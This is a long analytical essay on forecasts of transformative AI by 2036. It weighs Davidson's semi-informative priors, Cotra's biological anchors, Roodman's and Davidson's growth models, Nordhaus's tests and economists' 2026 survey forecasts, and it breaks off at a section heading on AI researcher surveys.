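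He measured growth from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations and $4.6 million to train. He assumed that computation would become a hundred times cheaper by 2036, and that the most expensive training run by then would cost either $100 million or $100 billion. The resulting probability was 7% with the lower figure and about 12% with the higher one.

Other compute versions start counting much later. One assumes that AGI was impossible until developers could afford to run a brain-sized program for two weeks, and that it has a 50% chance of arriving by the time they can use as much computation as all of animal evolution. Because developers had only recently reached the starting threshold, this version counts few past failures as evidence against success. It gave 13% for the cheaper run and 22% for the more expensive one. Davidson averaged four compute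 versions to get 15%, and admitted that the biological assumptions departed somewhat from the spirit of his report.

In late 2026, the forecasts from the compute versions depend on how much training runs have already grown. On Davidson's price forecast, a $100 billion run in 2036 would use about two million times as much computation as GPT-3. Each increase towards that size that has not produced AGI counts as a failed trial, so faster growth since 2020 lowers the remaining probability. The version tied to research effort drops below 10% once the largest run exceeds about 16 times GPT-3's computation, which companies passed years ago, while the version with the late start does so only at around 3,000 times.

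Davidson noted that spending on the largest runs had grown more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018. The last two rows of the table assume a thousandfold rise in computation in the six years after GPT-3, which would be consistent with that pace.

| Version | From 2021 to 2036 | From 2027 to 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar years, first trial 1/1000 | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| Calendar years, first trial 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
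| Calendar years, first trial 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| Researcher-years, central inputs | 7.9% | 5.0% |
| Compute tied to research effort, $100 billion run | 12% | 6.5% |
| Compute with late start, $100 billion run | 22% | 12% |

Training runs in 2036 could be larger than this. But to bring the research-tied version back to 10%, training compute would have to grow about 3.4-fold every year for ten years, or 200,000-fold in total. At the rate Davidson assumed, cheaper hardware would supply only about an 18-fold gain, so spending would have to rise about 12,000-fold. Even starting from $100 million, a single run would then cost more than a trillion dollars. So unless hardware gets cheaper much faster than he expected, only the versions with a late start stay above 10%.

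### How Davidson reached 8%

Davidson gave 30% of his initial weight to each kind of trial and the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then adjusted the weights for the absence of AGI by 2020, because versions that made AGI very likely by then should lose credibility. For example, someone might start with equal weights on first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000 per calendar year. After 64 years without AGI, the weight on 1/10 falls to about 7%, and the probability of AGI by 2036 is 5.4% instead of the 9.5% that fixed weights would give. Davidson's own mixture gave 7.5%, which he rounded to 8%.

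He regarded both ends of his range as fairly extreme, because each combines several pessimistic or several optimistic assumptions. For the 1% estimate he started from 1/1000, ignored compute, doubled the effect of each failure and assumed a 20% chance that AGI is impossible. For 18% he started from 1/100, assumed a $100 billion training run, put most of the weight on researcher-years and compute, and mostly counted failures only from about 2000 or later. He picked 2000 because a billion dollars could by then buy roughly as much computing power as a human brain has.

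The 8% estimate also falls with each year that passes without AGI. Davidson calculated that his central estimate would drop to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025. Another year without it lowers the figure to a little over 4%, if the remaining probability is spread roughly evenly over the years.

### Objections to the method

Critics can fairly object that someone else would have picked other reference classes. Reviewers, who included the philosopher Jeremy Strasser and the economist Robin Hanson as well as Hájek and Halpern, suggested alternatives such as ancient ambitions like immortality or turning lead into gold, hard business problems, and the long gap between Charles Babbage's designs and working computers. Davidson did not know what numbers these would give, and thought a reasonable person could differ from his estimates by a factor of three or more. The method also risks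 counting the failures twice, because anyone who chooses a first-trial probability today already knows that decades of research have not produced AGI.

This objection casts more doubt on the exact figure than on whether it is below ten percent. The calendar-year version gives 10% for the ten years after 2026 only if the first-trial probability is about 1/21. That value would have implied even odds of AGI by 1976, and Davidson thought anything above 1/50 was hard to justify. The researcher-year version has a smaller margin, since it reaches about 10% at 1/50.

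The estimate falls if attempts to automate work since ancient times also count as failed trials. Technology moved very slowly for most of that time, so Davidson weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress. The millennia before 1956 then amounted to between 139 and 220 modern years, and with a first-trial probability of 1/300, the 4.2% falls only to around 3%. Without this weighting, counting every year since 5000 BC as a failed trial lowers the probability by 2036 to about 0.2%.

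AGI may also need several separate parts, such as good planning, memory and social skills. Davidson modelled this by giving each part its own series of trials, while holding the chance of AGI within the first 100 years at 25%. This raises the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4% with two parts and to 6.9% with a hundred. The probability rises because AGI becomes very unlikely in the early decades, when few parts could have been finished, so more of the 25% falls in later decades.

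That result depends on not knowing how many parts remain. If three independent parts are still missing after 64 years of work on each, even Laplace's generous rule gives only a 20% chance of solving each part by 2036, and 0.8% for all three. A sceptic could use this to defend a very low probability, but would first have to show that the missing parts are independent. That is a strong assumption, because it implies that researchers who had easily solved 997 of 1,000 parts would have no reason to expect the last three to be easy. The sceptic would also have to examine AI systems to see which parts are missing, and the method does not allow that.

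Research is also not a series of independent attempts with a constant chance of success. Davidson replied that the trials are only a convenient way to produce a probability curve, and that other reasonable curves with the same inputs would change the result by less than a factor of two. He did not claim to have proved this. Doubling the calendar-year figure for late 2026 gives about 5%, and doubling his overall estimate gives between 8% and 9%, so this objection is less likely to push the method's estimate above ten percent now than it was in 2021.

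The most serious objection is that the method ignores visible progress. The person in isolation would make the same update whether AI research had stalled in 2020 or come within a month of AGI. GPT-3 enters the calculation only as an amount of computation. Davidson accepted this and wrote that, for some people, the excluded evidence is the most important. He defended the omission as a way to separate two questions: how likely AGI seemed before anyone looked at AI, and how much the evidence about AI should change that estimate.

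### A starting estimate below ten percent

The method is credible as a starting estimate. Davidson defined the event, published the formulas and inputs, linked to the academic reviews with his replies, and provided a tool for trying other assumptions. He proposed testing the method on technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter in the twentieth century but left this for future work, so the method's accuracy on other inventions is unknown. In late 2026, most versions, and the mixture of all of them, give less than ten percent.

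But Davidson expected other evidence to move the estimate. He thought the gap between existing systems and AGI should lower the probability for the next few years, while expert surveys and Cotra's work on the computation needed should raise it for the coming decades. Economic trends could push it either way. Epoch AI read the report mainly as an argument against dismissing AGI in the near term.

Raising the probability from a little over 4% to 10% requires evidence about two and a half times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it does not. In 2021, when the estimate was 8%, a ratio of 1.3 was enough. The passing years have therefore strengthened the sceptic's starting position, but to forecast below ten percent, the sceptic must still argue that everything people have learned from AI systems shifts the odds by less than a factor of about two and a half.

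## Biological anchors: a forecast from the computation of the brain

Davidson used computing power to measure how hard people have tried, whereas Ajeya Cotra asked how much of it transformative AI would need. Her 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimates when a developer could first afford to train a transformative model, meaning a single AI model that would amount to transformative AI if people ran many copies of it. This required estimating how much computation the training would take with 2020 methods and how much a developer could buy in each later year.

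Marvin Minsky, Ray Kurzweil and others made similar forecasts in the 1990s. They expected human-level AI at about the time when a computer as powerful as the brain would cost $1,000 or $10,000, which gave dates between 2010 and 2030. Cotra said on the AI podcast AXRP in 2021 that these dates were too early because the forecasters had underestimated how much computation it would take to find the right program. In machine learning, developers find the program by training a model, which for large models takes far more computation than running the trained model.

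### From a brain to a training run

Cotra started from a colleague's estimate of the computing power needed to run the brain's "software" at normal speed. A synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, fires about once a second, and the central estimate counts each firing as one to ten arithmetic operations. The cells themselves add little, because synapses outnumber them about a thousand to one. The total is about 10¹⁵ operations a second, give or take a factor of about 100.

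She then assumed that a transformative model would have to be ten times larger than the brain. The model would not need every human ability, which reduces the size required, but engineers' designs tend to be less efficient than evolution's. Cameras, for example, are bulkier than eyes and record less detail.

The cost of training also depends on how many examples the model needs and how long each one takes. A language model finds out after every word whether it guessed correctly, but a model learning the strategy game StarCraft may play for ten minutes before it finds out whether it has won. Cotra called this delay the effective horizon length. She measured it in subjective seconds, one of which is the time a model takes to process as much as a person does in a second. Roughly, then,

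C = F × H × D

where C is the computation for the training run, F is the number of operations per subjective second, H is the horizon length and D is the number of examples. Horizon length was her largest source of uncertainty. She allowed anything from one second to a billion seconds, or about 32 years, and divided that range into three of her six "anchors".

| Anchor | Assumption about training | Median computation (operations) | Weight |
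|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | about as efficient as a human growing up to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | brain-sized model, feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | brain-sized computation, but only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | brain-sized model, feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | brain-sized model, feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
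| Evolution | as much computation as all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None | more than any anchor implies | | 10% |

The medians come from Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022), a guide to Cotra's report. The guide gives the short horizon a weight of 15% and the long horizon 20%, but a working copy of Cotra's spreadsheet reverses them. This section uses the spreadsheet's weights.

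The weights were the most subjective part of the work. Cotra told Filan that nearly all her critics focused on them, some because they thought a lifetime's computation would be enough and others because they thought it would take as much as evolution used. A brain performs only about 10²⁴ operations in 30 years, not much more than training GPT-3 took. Cotra set the lifetime anchor's median far higher and still gave the anchor a weight of just 5%, because AI models always seemed to need much more practice than people. She also reasoned that if a million dollars' worth of computation were enough, someone would probably have built transformative AI already.

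Giving every anchor the same weight barely changed her median date but considerably changed the probabilities for the next five and ten years. So the near-term figures depend more on her judgment than the median does.

### What a developer could afford

Cotra assumed that from 2025 onwards the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. She assumed that spending on the largest training run would start at $1 billion in 2025 and double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of the largest national economy. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor.

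She based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on the OpenAI analysis of image recognition that Davidson also used, in which the computation needed had halved every 16 months. She chose a slower rate because nobody can work directly on a transformative task that no model can yet do, as many researchers do on narrow, easily measured problems like image recognition. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

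Multiplying these trends gives effective compute, which is the computation in a training run adjusted for improvements in algorithms since 2020. On Cotra's inputs, a developer in 2036 could spend about $45 billion on a single run, which would give roughly 10³¹ operations of effective compute. That is well above the lifetime median but a tenth of the short-horizon median. Each anchor has a wide range around its median, so the probability for 2036 came mostly from the lifetime anchor and the lower end of the short-horizon range.

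The model gave about an 8% chance that the training run would be affordable by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra later recalled her 2020 estimate for 2036 as about 15%, slightly lower than the 18% that Grilo and Holm found in her report. Both figures were above ten percent in 2020, but part of that probability was for years that have passed by late 2026. If more than about 5.6 of the 15 percentage points were for years before 2027, the chance for the remaining decade, given that transformative AI has not yet arrived, is below ten percent. That is possible, since the model gave 8% by 2030.

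These are probabilities that someone could pay for the training run. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) quotes Cotra on using them to forecast transformative AI. She expected them to be too high in the very short term, because data, testing or regulation could delay a project that had enough computing power. In the long term she expected them to be too low, because researchers would probably have found another way to build transformative AI. For dates 10 to 50 years ahead, she couldn't tell which error was larger, so she used the model's output as a rough forecast.

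Cotra did not try to model events that might halt AI research. One reader objected that if regulation delayed AI by 20 years, every forecast that ignored it would look bad in hindsight. He added that governments could regulate computing power more easily than most things, because chips come from a few very expensive factories.

### Cotra's revision of 2022

In August 2022, Cotra raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from about 15% to about 35%. She also gave 15% by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. The change for 2036 roughly tripled the odds, so she was treating what she had learned over two years as about three times more probable if transformative AI arrives by 2036 than if it doesn't.

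Her most important reason was that building transformative AI now looked easier. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. Now she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work in machine learning, because the resulting systems could help build the rest. If human developers needed ten years to build an AI scientist, AI developers that sped up the field tenfold would need one year.

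She also thought that models could learn this kind of work with short training horizons. In 2020 she had expected a transformative model to need to pick up unfamiliar skills quickly, an ability that might take very long training examples to learn. A system that only had to speed up AI research could probably do without that ability, so she gave explicit weight to the possibility that scaling up language models to roughly brain size would be enough.

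Cotra also corrected her estimate of the price of computation. A dollar in 2020 bought nearly ten times as much computation as she had thought, because newer chips were faster, large companies paid less for them, and developers used more of their capacity than she had assumed. Deep learning had continued to improve with scale, and on some benchmarks faster than forecasters predicted.

Other evidence pointed to a later date. Cotra had expected more companies to be making money from language models by then. New research also showed that a model of a given size should train on more data than she had allowed for. Although this was a more efficient way to train models, it pushed the forecast later because Cotra had fixed the model's size at about that of a brain, so more data meant more computation.

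Cotra's new figures were not entirely consistent. She put the probability of transformative AI at 10% by about 2026, which left only five percentage points for the years to 2030 and 20 for the next six. Readers saw no reason for the dip and suggested moving the 10% to 2027 or 2028. Taken literally, her figures give about a 28% chance that transformative AI arrives in the decade after 2026 if it hasn't arrived by then, and moving the 10% later would raise that slightly. Cotra warned that she expected her numbers to be volatile.

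### Superforecasters' inputs

Hadshar (2023), working with the Forecasting Research Institute, kept Cotra's anchors and still got less than ten percent for 2036 in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. The institute had asked superforecasters about computing costs in a 2022 tournament, and 31 or 32 of them answered each relevant question.

Their median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, whereas Cotra had assumed $1 billion for 2025. Their forecasts implied that spending would double every 8.4 years and the price of computation would halve every 4.1 years. They were more optimistic about algorithms, with a halving time of 1.6 years, though that question covered only image classification. The slow growth in spending lowered the result the most.

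Hadshar did not publish probabilities for 2036, so the superforecasters' figures for that year in the table are interpolations. The higher number in each range comes from a straight line between 2030 and 2050, and the lower one comes from assuming that the probability rises along the same curve as in Cotra's forecast. The aggressive and conservative inputs are the two ends of a 90% confidence interval for the median.

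| Inputs | 2030 | 2036 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 8% | 15–18% | 46% | 78% |
| Superforecasters, aggressive | 6% | 11–14% | 32% | 71% |
| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 6–8% | 20% | 60% |
| Superforecasters, conservative | 1% | 2–3% | 7% | 31% |

The median inputs therefore give transformative AI by 2036 a probability below ten percent. But they also imply that the most expensive training run would cost less than $100 million in 2036. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimates had shown that the forecast for 2024 spending was too low, and a dollar bought more computation than the top of the superforecasters' 90% interval for 2024. Cotra's forecast for computation per dollar was also wrong, but closer. The 6–8% estimate is not a credible forecast because events contradicted the assumptions that made it low.

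The forecast was not really the superforecasters' own, either. They probably would not have accepted Cotra's model, and they gave much lower probabilities when the institute asked them directly about explosive growth. A critic pointed out that the exercise left Cotra's anchors unchanged, although different anchors could bring the median forward to about 2030 or push it back almost indefinitely.

### The inputs by 2026

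In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander compared Cotra's assumptions with what happened. He relied on a 2025 review by John Crox, who had used Epoch AI's data to check a later model that Davidson built from Cotra's. Cotra's assumptions about spending and the price of computation were close. She had not allowed for longer training runs, which somewhat increased the total computation used.

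Her large error was in algorithmic progress, which she had expected to make computation about 1.3 times as effective each year. The actual figure was about 3. Overall, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. That gap compounds to a factor of nearly 700 over six years.

Alexander blames Cotra's choice of image classification as a guide. Researchers had already found the easy improvements there, while many remained to be found in language models. Cotra had considered that her evidence might be misleading, but she adjusted in the wrong direction.

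When Crox put the newer data into Davidson's model, the date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. Minsky and Kurzweil had proposed a range ending in 2030, which Cotra considered too early, and her own model had given less than a 10% chance of a date that early. Davidson's model also includes AI speeding up AI research, so 2030 is not quite the date Cotra's original model would give with corrected inputs.

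By a rough calculation, effective compute growing 10.7-fold a year from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ operations in 2020 reaches about 5 × 10²⁹ in 2026. That already exceeds the lifetime anchor's median, so the absence of transformative AI is evidence against that anchor, although Cotra never gave it much weight.

If spending stopped growing now, and chips and algorithms improved only at the slow rates Cotra assumed in 2020, effective compute would still reach about 10³² operations by 2036, the median for the short-horizon anchor. That anchor has 20% of the weight, and half of that lies below the median, so her anchors would give a probability of around ten percent. If effective compute instead grew 3.6-fold a year, it would reach about 2 × 10³⁵ operations by 2036 and pass the medium-horizon median as well. Anchors with medians up to that level have 65% of the weight.

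A sceptic can now get well below ten percent from the model only by assuming that progress almost stops or that training needs much more computation than Cotra's middle anchors suggest. Her worry that progress on measurable tasks overstates progress on transformative ones could support a somewhat lower figure, but the adjustment would have to be very large to offset a factor of 700.

Alexander thinks the choice of anchors turned out not to matter much. Keeping only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days would leave the forecast almost unchanged, because the anchors that need very little compute and those that need a great deal roughly cancel out. He also argues that the shortest horizons can be ruled out, since AI systems can do tasks that take people hours and have still not transformed the world. This argument is less convincing, because Cotra's horizon is the wait for feedback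 during training, and a model that learned from quick feedback may still be able to do long tasks.

### A useful bound or a misleading anchor

Karnofsky accepted most of the criticisms of the model before events had tested it. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build transformative AI through one enormous run of trial and error, and he doubted that computing power was the only obstacle. He wrote that a climate model is meant to include every major influence on temperature, whereas Cotra's model leaves out factors that are almost certain to affect when transformative AI arrives. In an earlier summary, he had also cited the model's many assumptions as a reason to doubt its reliability.

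He defended it as a way to set limits on reasonable forecasts. In the coming decades, developers would go from having too little computing power to run a human-sized model to having more than even cautious estimates of the amount needed. If some other obstacle then remained, people would have strong incentives and a long time to remove it. He therefore had trouble understanding anyone who put the probability by 2060 below 25% or above 75%.

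Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, rejected the whole approach. According to Astral Codex Ten, he distrusted the anchors and expected some new method to make the calculations irrelevant, because if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find a better one first. He also argued that a long, careful report full of alternative calculations persuades readers to take its conclusion seriously, even when its stated uncertainties are reasons to discard it.

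The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model, despite its detail, depended mainly on the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, and he criticised how little work had gone into the forecast for algorithms. Marius Hobbhahn, in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), thought algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected and arrived at a median of 2036. He also considered the model overconfident because it used single values for the rates of improvement instead of ranges. A range wide enough to include threefold yearly progress would have raised the probability for the 2030s.

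These critics were largely right about the weak points. Yudkowsky's new method has not appeared, at least in Alexander's judgment, but his broader argument that AI would probably come sooner than the 2050s looks better than it did in 2020. Cotra's basic assumption that larger training runs would keep producing better AI has also held, and other forecasters found her work worth building on. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, though critical, notes that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the scenario AI 2027, has praised the model.

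The large error in the model's inputs made its probability too low, which strengthens the case for Karnofsky's lower limit of 10% for 2036 and weakens the case for his upper limit of 50%. Neither limit fully accounts for the obstacles Karnofsky listed himself, such as the difficulty of assembling training data and practice environments for the hardest tasks. Someone who thinks those obstacles will take more than ten years to overcome can accept every number about computing power and still give transformative AI a low probability by 2036.

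## Economic growth: extrapolation, tests for acceleration and economists' forecasts

Cotra started from the computation that transformative AI might need, whereas growth economists start from its expected result, a world economy that grows many times faster than it does now. They ask whether history or recent data give any reason to expect such growth. World output grew by about 3.5% a year in the two decades to 2020. The growth rate would have to double roughly every three years from now on to pass 30%, the usual threshold for explosive growth, by 2036.

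### Roodman's extrapolation of world output

The argument for an early date relies on data that go back thousands of years. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The series starts at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, or 4 million people living on $400 a year each, and ends at $73.6 trillion. Annual growth first passed 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900.

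Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, described the acceleration with an equation in which growth depends on the size of the economy:

growth rate = s × Y^B

Y is world output, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly the economy's size affects its growth rate. If B is zero, the economy grows at a steady rate. Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by nearly half. His full model adds random shocks, such as plagues and wars, and a small term for depreciation. The actual series stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 simulated histories starting in 10,000 BCE.

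His companion essay, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, uses an example to explain why a larger economy might grow faster. Suppose an economy doubles its workers, machines and skills. It can run a second copy of everything, so output doubles. If it also doubles its technology, output quadruples, because everyone can use the same idea at once. The economy then has four times as much to reinvest, so in the next round all its inputs, including technology, triple and output rises ninefold.

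Anything that keeps following this equation becomes infinite at a finite date. In Roodman's preferred version, the median date is 2047, with a standard error of eight years, and other choices of data give medians between 2041 and 2060. Because new ideas take time to spread and the economy needs energy and natural resources, he took the result as a sign that the model stops being accurate at some point, rather than as a forecast of infinite output. In one simulation where economic activity used up natural resources, the explosion turned into a collapse. He concluded that the world economy is less stable than it looks, and that AI is the most plausible cause of another great acceleration.

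Roodman did not publish the share of simulations that reach 30% growth by 2036, but a later report lets us estimate it. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) uses his model to find the first year of 30% growth, with a median of 2043 and an 80% range of 2034 to 2065. The "2043–2065" in Karnofsky's table runs from the median to the top of that range, so it leaves out the half of the simulations that reach 30% growth before 2043. If a tenth of the simulations reach it by 2034, interpolation gives roughly 15 to 20% by 2036.

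### Why the model overpredicts recent growth

That estimate is above ten percent, but there are good reasons not to trust it. Without shocks and depreciation, Roodman's equation implies a growth rate of 1/(B × years left before the explosion). In 2020, with 27 years left, that comes to 6.7%, about twice the actual rate. Roodman himself reported that growth was faster in the nineteenth century, and slower in recent decades, than his model predicts from earlier data.

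An older forecast from the same equation has done worse. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the equation to world population and predicted that it would become infinite in November 2026. But the population growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

Davidson thinks slower population growth also explains why Roodman's model fails. For most of history, more output fed more people, who came up with more ideas, which raised output again. From about 1880, people in the richer countries had fewer children as their incomes rose. Higher output no longer led to more people, and growth in output per person in the leading economies settled at around 2% a year. Roodman's equation in effect assumes that this feedback loop still operates.

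Davidson built another version that keeps the acceleration but starts from the actual growth rate of about 3.5%. Its median date for explosive growth is about 40 years later, in the 2080s. Judging only by the growth record, he gave this version more weight than the original.

The original model's forecast has also moved later since 2020. If world output has grown by about 3% a year since 2019, it is now about 23% larger, whereas the equation implied an increase of nearly 70%. Restarting the equation from the smaller economy moves the explosion from 2047 to about 2051. By a rough calculation, the date by which a tenth of simulations reach 30% growth moves from 2034 to the late 2030s. So even the unadjusted model now gives explosive growth by 2036 a probability below ten percent. That is not a credible low forecast, though, because events have contradicted the assumption behind both the old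 figure and the new one.

### How AI could restart the acceleration

Davidson argues that AI could take over people's former role in the loop. If AI systems can do human jobs, a society can invest its output in building more of them. They produce more goods and do research, which raises output and pays for still more AI systems. The workforce can then grow as fast as the economy can build AI systems, whatever happens to birth rates.

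He found that this conclusion does not depend on the ancient data. Economists' ordinary models of twentieth-century growth often predict explosive growth too, under the assumption that capital can substitute very well for labor. In many of these models, this requires an elasticity of substitution above 1, which means roughly that enough capital can replace any worker. The models already allow for new ideas becoming harder to find, but with realistic inputs, the number of AI researchers grows fast enough to make up for it.

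The historical evidence for the loop is suggestive. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that had been cut off from each other for about 10,000 years, ranging from Eurasia to Flinders Island near Tasmania. Their technology in 1500 ranked in the same order as their initial populations. But five cases are few, and Eurasia may have led because it had better plants and animals to domesticate. Most papers on very long-run growth emphasise a single change around the Industrial Revolution instead of a smooth acceleration. Davidson thought the loop was probably important but not a complete explanation.

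The most serious objection concerns tasks that AI can't do. In Davidson's example, if machines make bread and cheese almost instantly but a person still has to assemble the sandwiches, production can go no faster than that person. This may be why automation failed to speed up growth in the last century. Davidson replied that full automation would leave no tasks that need a person, and that people would have huge incentives to remove any bottleneck, though he admitted that this was speculative. Physical experiments, mining and regulation could all slow growth. Even China, while catching up with richer countries, averaged only 9.5% growth a year between 1979 and 2018.

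He thought there was a more than 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time for explosive growth this century, and a more than one-third chance that explosive growth would follow if it did. Multiplying the two gives a more than 10% chance of explosive growth by 2100, but his actual estimate, given elsewhere in the report, was about 30%. He gave no figure for 2036, and thought that recent economic trends pointed away from explosive growth within the next 20 years.

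The same multiplication shows how a forecaster can be optimistic about AI and still give explosive growth a low probability. Suppose AI able to replace human labor has a one-in-three chance of leading to explosive growth. The probability of explosive growth by 2036 then reaches 10% only if there is at least a 30% chance that such AI arrives enough years before 2036 for people to build and use it on a huge scale. A forecaster who puts that chance at 20% gets less than 7%.

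### Nordhaus's search for early signs

If explosive growth were close, economic statistics might already show it. William Nordhaus, a Nobel Prize-winning economist at Yale, checked for this in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015). He uses "singularity" to mean a point after which improvements in computing and AI make economic growth rise sharply. The main question in his model is how easily information can substitute for conventional inputs such as labor.

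The economist Robin Hanson described one of the simulations in a blog post, *Failed Singularity Model*. In it, the number of workers stays constant, technology makes capital 10% more effective each year, and the elasticity of substitution between labor and information capital is 1.25. Because capital can replace workers, its share of income slowly rises, and growth accelerates even though the pace of innovation never changes.

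Nordhaus tested the model's predictions about productivity, wages, capital's share of income, and the price and quantity of capital against American data. For example, productivity growth should have been rising but was slowing, according to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post on the paper. The version Nordhaus published in 2021 had seven tests. By Davidson's account, five showed no movement towards a singularity, and the other two showed movement so slow that simple extrapolation puts the singularity around 2100. Data on information technology alone were slightly more favourable but still did not suggest a singularity in the next few decades.

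These tests deserve some weight because Nordhaus made the predictions specific enough to fail, and most did. But they assume that a singularity would build up gradually through the spread of information technology and would show in national statistics well in advance. They make no assumption about what the best AI systems can do. The data also stop around 2014, before modern language models existed, and Nordhaus called his conclusion tentative. Davidson lowered his probability of explosive growth by 2040 because of the tests, but hardly changed it for the second half of the century. He wasn't sure how much warning such statistics would give.

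### Estimates of AI's effect on productivity

More recent work estimates how much existing AI will add to productivity. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu put the gain at about 0.07 percentage points a year, as Karger, Kuusela and colleagues report in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). Over ten years that is roughly 0.7%. He considered which tasks AI could affect and how much firms would realistically gain in the near term. He concluded that most of the exposed tasks had low value, could not yet be automated reliably, or both.

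Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used similar reasoning but got an estimate at least seven times Acemoglu's. They started from estimates of the tasks that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, could perform with additional software, and calculated a gain of 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, depending on how widely firms adopt AI and how many tasks they can automate at a profit. A projection from the Wharton Budget Model put the total gain at only 1.5% of output by 2035.

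All of these estimates would leave growth close to its historical range. They also take AI's abilities as roughly given, so they address a different question from Davidson's. When Anton Korinek modelled an economy that already has AGI, productivity growth could exceed 18% a year. The gap between 0.07 and 18 comes mostly from what each economist assumes AI can do. Even if Acemoglu's estimate is right for the AI of 2024, it could be of very little use for predicting growth in 2036.

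Recent data do not contradict the low estimates. Karger and colleagues cite American evidence that, in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% relative to other workers. But a Danish study that found a similar decline could not link it to firms' use of AI. Karger and colleagues judged any effect of AI on the economy as a whole hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

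### What economists forecast in 2026

Karger and colleagues also asked people to forecast AI's abilities and its economic effects separately. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. In every group the median forecast for American economic growth was 2.5% a year. That is higher than the 2.0% that governments and private forecasters typically expect in the medium run and the 1.7% they expect in the long run, but it would not be close to a break with past growth.

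The respondents reached this number while expecting AI to keep improving. Karger and colleagues described three scenarios for 2030 and asked how likely each was to best match what happens. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It compresses years of research into months or days, outperforms every freelance software engineer, and runs robots that can work in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable at it as people are today. Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average, and gave 47% to a moderate one in which AI does nearly all freelance programming jobs that would take an expert five days.

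Even if the rapid scenario happens, the median economist expected growth of only about 3.5% a year in 2050. The American economy would then be 25% larger that year than under their main forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, gives their 80% interval for growth in 2050 as 1.0% to 7.0%. If a tenth of the probability lies above 7%, the rapid scenario adds only 1.4 percentage points to the chance of growth above 7% in 2050, and it must add even less to the chance of growth above 30%. AI that advances rapidly only after 2030 would add something, and the survey didn't ask about 2036, but it is hard to get a probability anywhere near ten percent from these answers.

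The economists explained that earlier technologies, such as electricity and computers, took decades to raise productivity. They also cited shortages of power and chips, an ageing population and trade wars as obstacles to growth. Some doubted that a developed country could sustain growth above 10%, because none ever has. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 expected AI to produce scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh such obstacles. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about long-run growth came mainly from different views of how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less from views of how fast AI would improve.

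The economists may not have thought through the rapid scenario. AI that does years of research in days, and does most work as cheaply as people, is close to the condition under which Davidson's models predict explosive growth. Karger and colleagues cite Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who estimate that if AI can broadly replace human labor, the chance of explosive growth by 2100 is about 50%. A top estimate of 7% seems low by comparison. But economists know more than most AI forecasters about how slowly firms change, and nobody has tested Davidson's models under the conditions that matter.

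### Slow growth and the arrival of capable AI

A probability below ten percent for explosive growth by 2036 is credible. Such growth would require developing AI that can replace most labor, building the machines, and avoiding any lasting bottleneck, all within ten years. Davidson's argument makes this conceivable but gives no reason to think it likely by that date. Superforecasters have given low probabilities to growth above 15%, and some economists interpret low interest rates as a sign that investors don't expect explosive growth.

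The same evidence is much weaker against the arrival of capable AI. If a few tasks that machines can't do hold back the economy, growth may look ordinary until AI can do nearly everything. Suppose ordinary growth in 2026 was 80% likely if AGI is coming by 2036 and 98% likely if it isn't. Seeing ordinary growth would then lower a 20% forecast of AGI only to about 17%.

The economists gave a 14% chance to a scenario much like AGI by 2030, six years before Karnofsky's deadline, while forecasting growth of 2.5%. The 14% is the chance that this scenario is the closest match to what happens, so the chance that AI has every ability in it is probably lower. But if they are right that growth would stay near 3.5% even in that scenario, ordinary growth today is hardly evidence that such AI is far away.

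## Surveys of AI researchers

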